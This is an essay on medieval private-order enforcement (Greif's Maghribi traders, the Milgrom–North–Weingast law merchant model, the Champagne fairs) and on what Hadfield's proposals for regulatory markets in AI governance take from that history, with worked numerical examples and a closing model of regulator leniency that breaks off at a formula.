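# The law merchant and reputation-based enforcement as precedents for AI governance

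## How could the Maghribi traders trust agents they could not watch?

Private-order enforcement means making people keep their agreements without using the state's coercive power. Two medieval cases dominate the study of it. One is the law merchant, the commercial rules said to have governed merchants across Europe, which Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast modelled in 1990. The other is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century and whom the economist Avner Greif made famous. Both cases now serve as precedents. The World Bank opened its *World Development Report* for 2002 with the Maghribis, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, cites this literature in her work on AI agents. These are AI systems that plan and act on general instructions, for instance by making purchases or contracts. How much a precedent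 can support depends on what actually happened, and specialists disagree about what happened among the Maghribis.

A merchant in Fustat, the old part of Cairo, who sailed to Palermo to sell flax risked storms and pirates and couldn't be in any other market meanwhile. With an agent in Palermo, he could stay at home and trade in several ports at once. But once the agent had the flax, he could disappear with it, sell it at a good price and report a bad one, or make little effort to sell it. From Fustat, the merchant could not easily tell any of this from bad luck. A court could do little better, since the witnesses lived across the sea and a contested suit could drag on for years. A merchant who expected theft would send no flax, and both men would lose a profitable trade.

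Fear for his reputation can keep an agent honest when no one is watching him. Under bilateral reputation, only the partner he cheated punishes him, while under multilateral reputation every member of a group does, including those he never harmed. Either way the punishment comes later, so it works only on people who care about the future. Economists express how much a trader cares with the discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that he gives to the next round of trade relative to this one.

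Multilateral punishment hurts more, but it is also harder to explain. Why would a merchant in Tunisia turn away a capable agent because he once robbed somebody else?

### Why a known cheater costs more

Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, answered with a model in which merchants can trust agents because of the wage they pay them. There are many merchants and even more agents, and they trade repeatedly. A merchant offers an agent a wage and hands over the goods. The agent either deals honestly and keeps the wage or steals, and the merchant then decides whether to keep employing him. The two may also part for reasons unrelated to anyone's conduct, such as a bankruptcy or a shift in trade.

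Write W for the wage, s for the chance of such an accidental parting, V for the value to an honest agent of holding the job, and U for the value of being out of work with a clean record. Then

V = W + δ(1 − s)V + δsU

An honest agent's job is worth V to him, which is this round's wage plus the value, discounted by δ, of either still having the job next round or looking for another. If he steals, he gets goods worth A and then becomes an unemployed cheater, which is worth C from next round on. He stays honest as long as V is at least A + δC, and the merchant pays the lowest wage that keeps him honest. That wage rises with a cheater's chance of being hired again, because a better chance raises C. It falls with an honest agent's chance of being hired again, which raises U, the value of being honest and unemployed, and therefore V. It also falls as δ rises.

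The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the mechanism. The agent can steal 100. Accidental partings happen in one round out of ten, an unemployed honest agent has an even chance of finding work each round, and idle agents earn nothing. The value of δ is 0.9 in every row except the last.

| Situation | Lowest wage that keeps the agent honest |
|---|---|
| Clean record, all merchants shun cheaters | 10.8 |
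| Known cheater, all merchants shun cheaters | 19.0 |
| Only the victim punishes, and cheaters find new work as easily as anyone | 59.5 |
| Clean record, all merchants shun cheaters, δ = 0.5 | 51.7 |

At a wage of 10.8, the job is worth 100 to an agent with a clean record, exactly as much as he could steal. It is worth less to a known cheater, because nobody else will hire him if an accident ends the job, so he would steal at that wage. A merchant would have to pay him 19 to keep him honest. Even a merchant who has never met the cheater's victim and feels no solidarity with him will therefore prefer to hire an agent with a clean record.

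In this example, multilateral punishment also makes trade possible. Suppose the venture brings in 150 and the merchant could make 100 without an agent. He can then pay an agent at most 50, which is enough to keep the agent honest if every merchant shuns cheaters, but not if only the victim does. Trade also fails if agents are impatient.

In the model, the shunning depends on accidental partings. Without them, both agents would cost 10, and no merchant would have a reason to care about an agent's past. It also depends on expectations, because a merchant avoids the cheater only if he thinks others will too. If traders expect only the victim to react, the cheater costs no more than anyone else, and only the victim reacts. Both patterns sustain themselves, and Greif used culture to explain why one society settled on the first and another on the second.

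Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants*, points out that the wage gap explains why other merchants avoid a cheater but not why the victim fires him. In the model, a replacement would be no more honest, and if nobody else has heard of the theft, the cheater will go back to work at the ordinary wage. So if finding a new agent costs anything, the victim says nothing and keeps him. Agents foresee this and steal, so merchants stop hiring them. The model avoids this outcome only if switching agents costs nothing or every merchant can observe every theft.

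Neither condition fits the history very well. Greif himself had written that switching was costly. It is also doubtful that every theft was observed, since one trader told a correspondent the name of the owner whose goods he was holding and added that nobody else knew. Harbord's repair draws on Greif's description of Maghribi practice, in which traders shunned a cheater until he compensated his victim. Compensation gives the victim a reason to act. In the illustration, the agent would hand back up to 89 of the 100 rather than lose his future in the trade.

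Compensation also gives merchants a reason to lie, because they can profit from a false accusation. Harbord assumes that other agents may cheat an exposed liar for one round without penalty. With the numbers above, lying is unprofitable only if the community catches at least 42 per cent of liars. That would explain why Maghribi agents took such care to do business in front of witnesses. The community therefore also needs somebody to establish who cheated whom. In the 1990 model, the judge does this as keeper of records.

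### What was in the storeroom

Historians know the Maghribis almost entirely from the Cairo Geniza, a storeroom in a Fustat synagogue where people put papers that might include the name of God. Moshe Gil's edition of the traders' papers contains 818 documents. Most are letters between merchants and agents, and Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, counts 55 accounts and 26 court documents among the rest.

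About three quarters of the agency relations in these papers took the form of *suhba*, or formal friendship, in which traders did services for one another without pay. In an example from Bernstein's *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* (2019), a great merchant might ask a minor one to spend two weeks gathering flax, and fully return the favour with a short letter of introduction. Neither could sue the other for laziness or poor work. Most agency therefore relied on something other than law, which supports Greif's thesis but fits less well with his model, which depends on wages. Greif suggested to Bernstein that a merchant could provide the wage premium as better service. Bernstein doubts it, because better service would have raised what the partner owed in return. Harbord avoids this problem with a second model, which treats each trader as both merchant and agent and predicts unpaid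 service.

The most debated case is that of Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem. Around 1055, word spread that he had embezzled a Maghribi elder's money, and the rumored sum grew from a hundred to five hundred to a thousand gold coins. Abun wrote to Hayyim, a former associate who represented the merchants of Sicily, that Hayyim was now ashamed to receive his letters. He complained that nobody had suffered such repudiation. In another letter he wrote that no one in those lands would do business with him. Greif sees this as multilateral punishment, because people Abun had not harmed were cutting him off. According to Greif's 1993 account, they took him back after he compensated the victim.

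Greif compares the Maghribis with twelfth-century Genoese merchants, who he holds relied on bilateral reputation backed by courts, and he predicts several differences. Where a whole group punishes cheating, an agent who also trades on his own account should be safer to hire, because other traders can withhold what they owe him. Among the Maghribis, 71 per cent of the traders who appear repeatedly worked as both merchant and agent, against 21 per cent in mid-twelfth-century Genoa. News about other people's agents should also be worth more where everyone punishes. Some 15 per cent of the content of the Geniza letters concerns the conduct of other traders, while none of the thousands of letters in one Genoese family's archive broadcasts the details of a deal to outsiders. Outsiders should be expensive to hire where the group punishes, because they have no future in the group to lose. Greif finds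 between six and ten Muslims among at least 550 Maghribi agents and partners. In Genoa, non-Genoese carried or received at least 18 per cent of the value that merchants sent abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164.

These gaps are large, but the comparison is rough. One figure for outsiders counts people and the other counts money. The Genoese family archive dates from the sixteenth century. The Genoese evidence for the twelfth century comes from notaries' registers, while the Maghribi evidence comes mostly from letters. Because notaries record contracts, their registers would make almost any group of merchants look legalistic, even if its members also shared information by word of mouth.

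### Coalition, courts or network

The main criticism came from two Cambridge economists, Edwards and Ogilvie, who argued in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008) that the Maghribis had courts and used them. Traders went first to the Jewish courts and could go on to the Muslim ones, and informal friendships usually existed alongside formal partnerships with written shares in profit and loss. In the version published in the *Economic History Review* in 2012, they deny that any of Greif's examples shows a coalition. They see a network of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts but had no clear membership and excluded nobody.

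They object that Abun's accuser spoke in a court of law, that the rumour was about robbing the government, and that the merchant who shunned Abun was 315 miles away in Alexandria, not in Sicily. Greif replies that the word translated as "court" is *majlis*, which can mean any hall where people gather, and that Abun only feared what might happen if the rumours reached the authorities. He calls the distance marginal, which seems right. Greif's case is stronger here, and the letter does look like evidence that third parties punished Abun.

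It is not evidence of a closed group, though. Greif says that he never described an exclusive coalition and that his theory predicts a few outside agents. But his 1989 definition, which Edwards and Ogilvie quote at length, has each coalition merchant employing "only member agents" and all of them agreeing never to employ anyone who cheated a member. The thesis he defends in 2012, that news travelled widely and that uninvolved traders acted on it, is easier to believe, but it claims less than the 1989 version.

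The dispute over courts is largely about how many cases the documents record. Greif wrote in 1993 that the Maghribis went to court, but he argues that courts did little to keep overseas agents honest. In his critics' references, he finds at most four disputes over agency among Maghribis, one of which they cite thirteen times. He counts 29 court papers among the 745 documents in the main part of Gil's edition, which is odd because he counts only 26 in the full 818. Of the 29, twelve concern trade and at most six concern disputes over agency. Edwards and Ogilvie answer that the storeroom is a biased sample because Muslim courts required Arabic script, and papers in Arabic script were less likely to be put there. Greif points out that many of them were.

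His best quantitative evidence comes from comparing two kinds of case in the same papers. When an agent died abroad, the law sent his estate to court. The documents contain thirteen such cases and only six disputes over agency, even though merchants dealt with agents throughout their lives.

Even so, low counts can't settle the matter. Greif concedes that few lawsuits could mean either that the court was useless or that it was so effective that nobody dared to cheat. The same is true of boycotts, of which he has very few examples. The individual cases are more informative. In 1085 a trader in Alexandria set about suing a partner who had sent him neither accounts nor money for some ten years, which suggests that the court was not much of a deterrent. Around 1040 a merchant in Fustat named Ya'qub petitioned the Jewish court several times against Yahya, his agent in Tunisia, without success.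 He then threatened to publicise the affair among the Jewish communities "in east and west". When a power of attorney against Yahya reached Tunisia, people there turned hostile to him and his debtors stopped paying.

Edwards and Ogilvie take Yahya's case as proof that the legal system worked, and say that the withheld money belonged to his father's estate. Greif takes it as proof that reputation worked. The more natural reading is that the legal document publicized the case and the other traders did the punishing. Greif himself accepts that courts made misconduct public. On this reading, the courts and reputation worked together.

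Jessica Goldberg, a historian of the Geniza whom both sides quote, also took a position between them. *Making Reputation Work* (Goldberg 2011) accepted much of the criticism of Greif but kept a role for the business community acting as a group, though a rather different role from the one he had proposed. Goldberg (2012) then reconstructed the merchants' world from letters, accounts and court testimony, and by this point she had become more skeptical of the coalition. In passages that Bernstein quotes, she finds no evidence that the community ever excluded a full merchant or had the power to do so, and she calls reputation "a very minor plank" on top of market and legal institutions. Greif cites her earlier view, from her 2005 dissertation, that the merchant community did much of the work of enforcement.

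Bernstein, a law professor who worked from about 200 letters in English translation, thinks reputation could have done more than Goldberg allows, without a coalition that kept a list of members or agreed on boycotts. Traders in each town met daily in the market and the synagogue, so gossip spread easily. Between towns, a few large merchants and official merchants' representatives wrote to one another regularly. Network theorists call this pattern of tight clusters with a few links between them a small world. Anyone in it can learn about anyone else in two or three steps. A trader in Tunisia who wondered about a man in Fustat only had to ask somebody who wrote to somebody there.

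Goldberg found that off the postal routes, where letters did not flow, more than half of the transactions ended in a complaint about the agent or a report of loss. This supports the account, but it is only suggestive, because remote places may have been worse for trade in other ways too. Bernstein admits that the surviving papers do not allow a full map of who knew whom, and claims only that reputation could have supported the trade.

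According to the same article, large merchants could put far more pressure on small agents than small agents could put on them, which may be the most awkward point for everyone who uses the Maghribis as a model. About 85 per cent of the letters went to two great merchants of Fustat, Ibn Awkal and Nahray ben Nissim, or to Fustat traders who dealt with them directly. In all five of the letters that Greif and his critics dispute, the person who punishes, or whose anger somebody fears, is a large or well-connected trader. Small agents covered losses themselves to keep such men happy. But when Nahray ignored letters and neglected other people's goods, his correspondents made excuses for him.

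Part of Greif's thesis still holds. The wage argument is sound where news of cheating spreads and traders expect one another to act on it, because avoiding a cheater is then in each trader's own interest. Third parties did punish cheaters, and even Edwards and Ogilvie grant that reputation among a wider circle helped to enforce contracts. But the evidence does not support the idea of a closed coalition, or of a trade that managed without law, though perhaps no one really believed the latter. It is also doubtful that reputation disciplined the powerful. Ibn Awkal once sent silver to the Tahertis, a leading Tunisian family, to be sold in Spain. They melted it down for their own use, and the two houses still traded with each other for another four years.

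## What did judges without police powers add at the Champagne fairs?

The Maghribis got their news from people they knew, but at the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the thirteenth century, a Flemish cloth seller might deal once with an Italian spice merchant and never see him again. Six fairs a year rotated among four towns in the county of Champagne, and each lasted about six weeks. Merchants sometimes sold from samples and promised to deliver or pay later, which gave them many chances to cheat. A merchant who lost a case could go home instead of obeying the judge. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) argues that fear for his reputation could make him obey, but that reputation depended on records the judge kept.

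In their model, each trade is a prisoner's dilemma. If both traders are honest, each earns 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. If both cheat, each gets 0, which can also represent refusing to trade. Compared with honest trade, cheating hurts the victim more than it helps the cheater, so honest trade is best for the two together. But in a single trade, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

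### When everyone knows, and when nobody does

Suppose first that every trader learns how his partner behaved in the previous round. Traders change partners constantly, but a cheater's next partner punishes him by cheating him in turn. If the cheater is honest in that round, and so loses β, he returns to good standing. By Theorem 1, honest trade can then sustain itself if δ is at least (α − 1)/(1 + β) and at least β/(1 + β). The first condition makes cheating unprofitable, since the cheater gains α − 1 now and loses 1 + β in the next round. The second makes it better to take the punishment at once than to dodge it and face it again. If α is 7 and β is 6, both fractions are about 0.86.

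So multilateral reputation can work even if no two traders ever meet again, but the next partner needs a reason to punish a cheater. In Greif's model, merchants avoid a known cheater because he costs more to hire. In Milgrom and colleagues' model, the punisher earns α by cheating the offender, who doesn't resist, and a trader who lets a cheater off becomes a target himself. Milgrom and colleagues regard the threat of becoming a target as the more general reason, because joining a real boycott often means turning down a profitable deal.

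In Theorem 2, each trader knows only his own past dealings. Two endless lines of traders pass each other in opposite directions, so nobody meets the same partner twice, and nothing a trader does can affect the people he meets later. A trader therefore loses nothing by cheating, and everyone cheats at every opportunity. The paper acknowledges that this is an extreme case. The economist Michihiro Kandori had shown that honest trade could survive without traders knowing others' past dealings if they met in other patterns, but that a small disturbance would make it collapse.

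A complete public record of everyone's conduct would solve the problem only if people used it, and it would be very expensive to keep. A trader who checks his partner's past helps to deter cheating against everyone, but he bears the cost himself, and his later partners won't know if he skips the check. A victim also has little reason to report a theft once the money is gone.

### What the judge does

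The judge gives traders a selfish reason to do both. Each round runs as follows:

1. Each trader may pay Q to ask the judge whether his partner has any unpaid judgments. Both partners learn the answer.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader whose partner cheated him may appeal to the judge at a cost of C, but only if he made a query in step 1.
4. The judge, who for now is honest and never makes mistakes, awards the victim a judgment of J.
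5. The cheater pays, at a cost to himself of f(J), or refuses, which costs him nothing.
6. The judge permanently records any judgment that remains unpaid.

Paying a judgment J costs a merchant f(J), which is at least J because he may lose value in turning his assets into a payment. Traders deal honestly only when both have queried the judge and neither has an unpaid judgment.

The restriction in step 3 gives traders a reason to query the judge. A trader who makes no query cannot appeal, so his partner can cheat him safely. He pays for the query to protect himself, and in doing so he learns whether he should refuse to deal with his partner. The judge also earns fees when there are no disputes. Almendares (2025), in *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, stresses how little information this takes. A trader needs to know only whether his partner has any unpaid judgments, not the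 partner's whole history, and a cheater who has paid up starts again with a clean record.

Theorem 3 gives the condition under which all this holds together:

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)]

The left side is the present value of future honest trade, at 1 − Q a round. It must be at least as large as f(J), the cost of paying the judgment, or the cheater will refuse to pay. On the right, f(J) must be at least α − 1, or a trader could profit from cheating even after paying the judgment. It must also be at least f(C), so that the award covers the cost of the appeal, or the victim won't complain to the judge. The judgment therefore has to be large enough to deter cheating and make complaints worthwhile, but small enough that a cheater will pay it without being forced.

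The paper's most demanding numerical example sets Q at one third, C at 3, α at 7 and δ at 0.9, and assumes that assets lose half their value when they change hands. Future trade is then worth 2/3 × 0.9/0.1, or 6. For the victim to receive the 3 that his appeal costs, the cheater must give up 6, which is also α − 1. Both sides of the condition equal 6, so the system only just works. The paper lists the judgment as 6, but that figure fits only as the cost to the cheater, because if the victim received 6, the cheater would have to give up 12 and would leave. The 3 that the victim receives pays for his appeal but makes up none of what he lost in the trade.

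This example has no slack. The table changes one value at a time. Its last row goes beyond the model, which assumes that an outcast earns nothing.

| Change to the example | Value of future trade | Least that a judgment must cost the cheater | Does honest trade hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | Just |
| Queries are free | 9 | 6 | Yes |
| δ falls to 0.8 | 2.7 | 6 | No |
| Transfers lose 60 per cent of their value | 6 | 7.5 | No |
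| An outcast can earn 0.2 a round elsewhere | 4.2 | 6 | No |

When the system works, nobody cheats, so nobody pays for an appeal or a judgment. Traders pay only Q, the cost of checking up on a trading partner, in every round. Milgrom and colleagues use this to explain why states eventually took over. A state that can seize a cheater's property does not need traders to check up on one another, so it can save them Q. On their account, enforcement was possible before states took over, but states made it cheaper. In the model in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions* (Masten and Prüfer, 2013), communities and courts tend to support different kinds of transaction, but the existence of courts weakens enforcement by the community.

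### What if the judge is dishonest?

A judge who controls everyone's record can also use it to extort bribes. Suppose he threatens to report an unpaid judgment against a trader with a clean record unless the trader pays him. Suppose also that he cannot back down from the threat and that the trader cannot warn anyone else.

Theorem 4 shows that the trader may still refuse. He expects that if he pays once, the judge will come back for more in every later round and take all his profits. Paying therefore ends his future in honest trade, so he might as well cheat today's partner. He would earn α − Q, less the bribe, and nothing afterwards. If he refuses, he loses today's trade but keeps 1 − Q in each later round. He will refuse a bribe of any size if

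α ≤ 1 + (1 − Q)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ)

A judge who makes the threat then loses a fee and gets nothing for it.

The numerical example fails this test because the right side is 6.33 and α is 7. A trader would pay a bribe of up to two thirds, cheat his partner and give up on honest trade. He would refuse only if δ were about 0.909 or higher. The gap is small, but the paper's other two examples also fail, because all three only just satisfy Theorem 3 and Theorem 4's condition is always stricter. So none of the examples of a working system would survive this kind of extortion, at least not in the way Theorem 4 describes.

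Milgrom and colleagues thought it would be hardest to prevent a different bribe, in which a cheater with an unpaid judgment pays the judge to hide it. The cheater could then cheat again, earn α − Q (6.67 in the example), and share the money with the judge. An extorted trader knows he is being extorted, but here both parties to the bribe gain, and the next victim cannot tell whether the cheater had a hidden record or was cheating for the first time. The paper does not solve this problem, which also arises whenever AI companies pay the auditors who assess them.

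### Was there a law merchant?

The model accompanied a broader historical account, which Benson (2010) states most strongly. Benson claims that merchants produced, judged and enforced their own customary law, and that by the end of the eleventh century this law governed virtually all commerce in Europe and the Middle East. Milgrom and colleagues cited Benson's earlier work for a similar claim about most commercial transactions in Europe.

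Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, divides the thesis into three claims, that the law was universal, independent of other legal orders, and based on custom. People have argued about these claims for at least 120 years. Researchers have found virtually no evidence of a universal customary law in the archives. In the Middle Ages, the term "lex mercatoria" appears only in England, where it nearly always refers to special procedures for merchants, not to rules about their contracts.

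Emily Kadens, a law professor, argues in *The Medieval Law Merchant* (2015) that merchants had many customs, most of them local. Even maritime law, the favourite example of a shared custom, had differing rules on payment. If a ship sank and the crew saved some of the cargo, one rule in Lübeck made the merchant pay half the freight on the saved goods and another made him pay the full freight. Under the statutes of the Hanseatic League, an association of northern trading towns, the amount depended on how far the ship had got. Merchants' manuals covered weights, prices and bookkeeping, but Kadens has found none that sets out a customary law of sales for long-distance traders.

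The courts don't fit the story very well either. Sachs (2012) finds in *Conflict Resolution at a Medieval English Fair* that merchants at English fairs often sued in local courts of general jurisdiction, which kept formal procedures and traditional methods of proof. Sachs (2006) complains in *From St. Ives to Cyberspace* that advocates of corporate self-regulation now use the myth to treat global companies as descendants of the wandering merchants and urge them to write their own law.

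In a weaker version of the thesis, merchant law was only "largely" customary and "essentially" the same everywhere. Dyble accepts that merchants created some new legal principles and that these gradually crossed borders. But the process took centuries and was still unfinished in 1500, so it is poor evidence that a separate legal system existed at any particular time. The historians clearly have the stronger argument.

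None of the model's four theorems needs a uniform law, or a law that merchants made. The judge only has to work out who cheated, and he could do that under the law of Provins or of the Church. Milgrom and colleagues wrote that he might be a local official, and that at Champagne the local lord could appoint him.

### Who judged at Champagne?

The judges' power to use force matters much more, because the model assumes they had none. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) conclude flatly in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* that the fairs had no private judges. The count of Champagne ran four levels of courts. From the 1170s he also appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1220s were holding a court throughout each fair. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. When they dismissed a Genoese merchant's claim in 1306, he appealed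 to the Parlement of Paris, the French king's high court.

Towns and religious houses ran courts too, and foreign merchants chose among them. A priory in Provins had jurisdiction over the whole town for the first seven days of the autumn fair, and its court was busy enough to sit until midnight on the seventh. Kadens (2004), in *Order within Law, Variety within Custom*, argues more broadly that merchant custom might not have worked at all without police power behind it.

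Milgrom and colleagues can reply that their original paper called the model "a stylization, not set in a particular locality at a particular date". But they also wrote that many of its main features matched practices at the Champagne fairs, and their own description of the fairs is hard to reconcile with that claim. They explained that merchants there did not have to make queries because the fairs controlled who came in and the authorities jailed anyone they caught cheating. If officials check everyone at the gate, traders don't need a reward for checking one another, so the link between query and appeal is unnecessary. And if officials can jail a cheater, his payment is hardly voluntary.

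The courts' power ended at the border, however, and the model is more useful here than its critics suggest. After about 1260, the wardens could write to the authorities of a town sheltering a debtor and, after at least three letters, threaten to ban all merchants under those authorities from the fairs. The results were mixed. London's authorities put the wardens off for seven years, and Florence's once replied that they were too busy. Edwards and Ogilvie find only two mentions of bans before 1260, neither over an ordinary merchant's debt, although the fairs had already flourished for eighty years.

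Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that merchants paid their debts in those eighty years because a defaulter could escape the courts only by staying away for good, and the fairs were too profitable to give up. This is the left side of Theorem 3, with a bailiff in place of the judge's records: the merchant pays because his future trade is worth more to him than the debt. The history supports the idea that access to a valuable market can make people pay when no court can reach them, but it does not show that this would have been enough without a bailiff waiting for them when they came back. Edwards and Ogilvie don't deny that informal reputation also played some part, but nobody can say how large it was.

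Kadens also doubts that merchants needed a judge to tell them whom to trust. Innkeepers passed on gossip and stood surety for their guests' debts. Brokers knew who was reliable, notaries read contracts aloud to witnesses, and town criers publicly summoned debtors to court. This is a good objection to the assumption that strangers know nothing about one another. It is a weaker objection to the general idea, since brokers and notaries also spread information about reputations, and notaries partly inspired the model. Medieval merchants had many sources of this information, while the model has only one.

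A more serious problem is that a bad reputation did not always ruin a merchant. In the mid-fourteenth century, the Hanseatic League expelled the German merchant Tideman Bloumeroot and forbade its members to enter partnerships with him or ship goods in the same vessel. Kadens recounts that he became a citizen of Bruges, set up as a moneychanger and died ten years later as one of the richest men in town. The boycott failed because he could do business elsewhere, as in the last row of the table. Milgrom and colleagues admit that their model doesn't fully explain trade beyond a single centre, or how news of a cheat would travel between centres.

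The end of the fairs is relevant to Theorem 4 if we substitute a ruler for the judge. The counts earned a great deal from the fairs, so they had reason to treat merchants well. In 1148, after a French nobleman robbed some moneychangers on their way to Provins, Count Thibault II demanded compensation for them and complained that such an injury threatened "the ruin of my fairs". The French crown took over Champagne in 1285. In 1291 it arrested Italian merchants and freed them only when they agreed to pay large sums. In January 1297, at the start of a conflict with Flanders, its officials arrested every Flemish merchant at the Lagny fair and sold their goods.

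According to the figures that Edwards and Ogilvie use, the tax yield of five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9. New taxes may have inflated the 1296 figure, but the later yield was also far below the 5,800 livres of about 1275. Kadens follows an older view that the trade in goods was already declining by the 1260s and 1270s, before the French kings arrived. That view is hard to reconcile with the doubling of revenue between 1212 and the 1270s at Bar-sur-Aube, the one fair whose earlier yield is known. Merchants did take their business elsewhere, much of it to Bruges. In the theorem, the prospect of losing business keeps the judge honest, but it did not restrain a king who wanted money for a war.

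## What does Hadfield take from this history for regulating AI companies?

Hadfield cites the medieval cases when she writes about AI agents, but not when she proposes a new way to regulate AI companies. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe that private organisations can make markets work by keeping records of past behaviour or by forming clubs that can exclude people. They write that such solutions "played a significant role in the commercial revolution" before the regulatory state emerged, and cite the 1990 model of the judge and *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994), which is about merchant guilds.

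The guild paper is about rulers who rob merchants rather than merchants who cheat one another. A ruler who taxes trade has a reason to protect it. But when trade is already at its most profitable level, he loses almost nothing if one more merchant leaves, so he can rob a merchant even if that merchant and a few friends then leave. Only a boycott by nearly everyone would hurt him, and he can break it by offering good terms to anyone who stays. In the 1994 model, a guild solves the problem if it can both call a boycott and force its own members to join. When Norwegians plundered a German ship in 1284, the German trading towns cut off Norway's grain, sent ships to stop smugglers and expelled Bremen for refusing to take part. Norway gave in. Hadfield and Koh count guilds among the private solutions, but these towns were public authorities that used force.

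Hadfield's papers on regulating AI companies make little use of this history. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) and *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) don't mention medieval trade. The 2026 paper traces its proposal to chapter 10 of Hadfield's book *Rules for a Flat World* (2017) and builds on recent theories in which governments set goals and leave the methods to others. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) does mention medieval guilds, but as bodies to which rulers gave charters and exclusive rights to trade. Her source is a book by Sheilagh Ogilvie, one of Greif's main critics.

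So the proposal doesn't depend on whether merchants at the Champagne fairs governed themselves. But it shares the 1990 model's problem of relying on an enforcer whose income comes from fees.

### Private regulators, public goals

Western governments have no precise test of whether an AI system is fair or robust, a gap that Hadfield and Clark call the technical deficit. By comparison, a soft toy fails Canada's safety rules if a sample of its fabric catches fire within one second and the flame travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Industry standards do not fill the gap. One AI standard from the International Organization for Standardization, a private body, calls for a company to adopt objectives such as fairness and document what it does about them, but lets the company decide what those objectives mean.

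Hadfield and Clark would not want engineers to decide how much efficiency to give up for equal treatment. A private institute could safely write steamboat boiler standards in 1836 because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, but people disagree about this trade-off. The engineers on standards committees also mostly work for companies that will use the standards. Hadfield and Clark call it a democratic deficit when governments leave such choices to these engineers.

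Governments can write more precise rules. One Chinese standard, for example, requires a generative AI model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. But a precise rule isn't necessarily a good one, and Hadfield and Clark point out that nobody yet knows how this one will affect the quality and cost of AI systems.

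In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses several private regulators, which can be firms or nonprofits. Every company in the field must buy regulatory services from one of them. The regulator works out what its customers must do to reach the outcomes, checks that they do it, and can fine them if they don't. Companies may switch regulators, so regulators compete to be cheaper and less burdensome. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a regulator's licence.

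Hadfield and Clark want competition because they think regulating AI well will require inventions that civil servants are unlikely to make, including AI that monitors other AI. A market would give engineers and investors a reason to develop and fund them. The United States already has a private regulator for securities brokers, FINRA, which can fine brokers or expel them from the market. But FINRA has no competitors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules. Hadfield notes that some scholars think it has turned into something like a government agency.

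To limit bias in hiring, Hadfield suggests that the government could forbid hiring tools to produce disparities that a court would find illegal under US discrimination law, or it could choose one statistical measure and set a limit. Suppose it requires every tool to select women at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for men, and vice versa. One private regulator might inspect the data that developers use to train their tools, while another samples the tools' decisions every month. The maker of a tool hires the second regulator. In the first sample (the numbers are invented), the tool selects 200 of 500 men and 140 of 500 women. The women's rate is 70 per cent of the men's, so the regulator orders a correction.

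The government takes its own samples from the tools that each regulator has approved. If 3 per cent of one regulator's tools miss the target and 20 per cent of its rival's do, the rival may lose its licence, and its customers will have to find another regulator. The government doesn't need to know how to repair a biased tool, but it does have to choose how to measure bias. That choice is political, because no tool can satisfy all of the many possible measures.

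Hiring suits the scheme because employers make thousands of decisions that an auditor can count. The scheme is much harder to apply to Hadfield and Clark's most detailed example, in which private regulators would test whether AI models could help terrorists make biological weapons. The government can't wait for attacks and count them, so a group of experts would judge whether a regulator's tests justify "high confidence" that a model is safe. These experts would assess methods more than outcomes, and they would need much of the knowledge that governments are said to lack. Hadfield and Clark concede that governments will have to recruit technical experts in any case.

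Private regulators could also work across borders. In another of Hadfield and Clark's examples, seven regulators check facial recognition systems using three different methods. Canada accepts all seven regulators, Japan accepts six and the United Arab Emirates four. A company can enter a country's market by hiring a regulator licensed there, so governments don't have to agree on a method. A company that refuses to hire one loses access to that market, as merchants who defaulted may have lost access to the Champagne fairs.

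### Who pays the judge?

The two schemes differ in who sets the aim, who pays, who punishes and what stops corruption.

| | The judge in the 1990 model | A regulatory market |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aim? | The traders, who all gain from honest trade | The government |
| Who pays? | The trader whom a partner might cheat | The company that might do harm |
| Who punishes? | Other traders, who stop dealing honestly with anyone who has an unpaid judgment | The private regulator, with the government behind it |
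| What stops corruption? | The judge's wish to keep earning fees | Government audits, and the regulator's fear of losing its licence |

The evidence that public courts ran the Champagne fairs does little to weaken the case for regulatory markets, because the state supplies the coercion in them. It counts against the idea that companies could govern themselves without the state, an idea Hadfield also rejects. She points out that a private system for identifying AI agents could bind only its own members, and Clark and Hadfield write that private regulation of AI should not be entirely voluntary. The fairs had public officials and a choice of courts, so they arguably resembled a regulatory market more than they resembled the 1990 model.

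The difference in who pays is more troubling. A trader who pays to query the judge wants a true answer, but an AI company that pays a regulator wants approval, and the job applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool are not the regulator's customers.

According to Clark and Hadfield, investors originally paid credit rating agencies for information about bond risk. In the 1970s the agencies began charging the issuers instead, who needed good ratings to sell their bonds to banks and pension funds. In the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies cut whole classes of securities from the top rating to junk practically overnight.

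### Would companies choose lenient regulators?

If companies can switch regulators, they may pick the one that demands least. Hadfield replies that a private regulator's market share "drops to zero" if the government finds that it has failed to deliver the required outcomes. The strength of this reply depends on how likely the government is to detect such failures.

Suppose that leniency would raise a regulator's yearly income by a fraction g, and that each year the government catches a lenient regulator with probability p and closes it. A strict regulator always keeps its licence. If regulators weigh the future by the discount factor δ, as the medieval traders do in the models, leniency doesn't pay as long as

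g ≤ pδ/(1 − δ)

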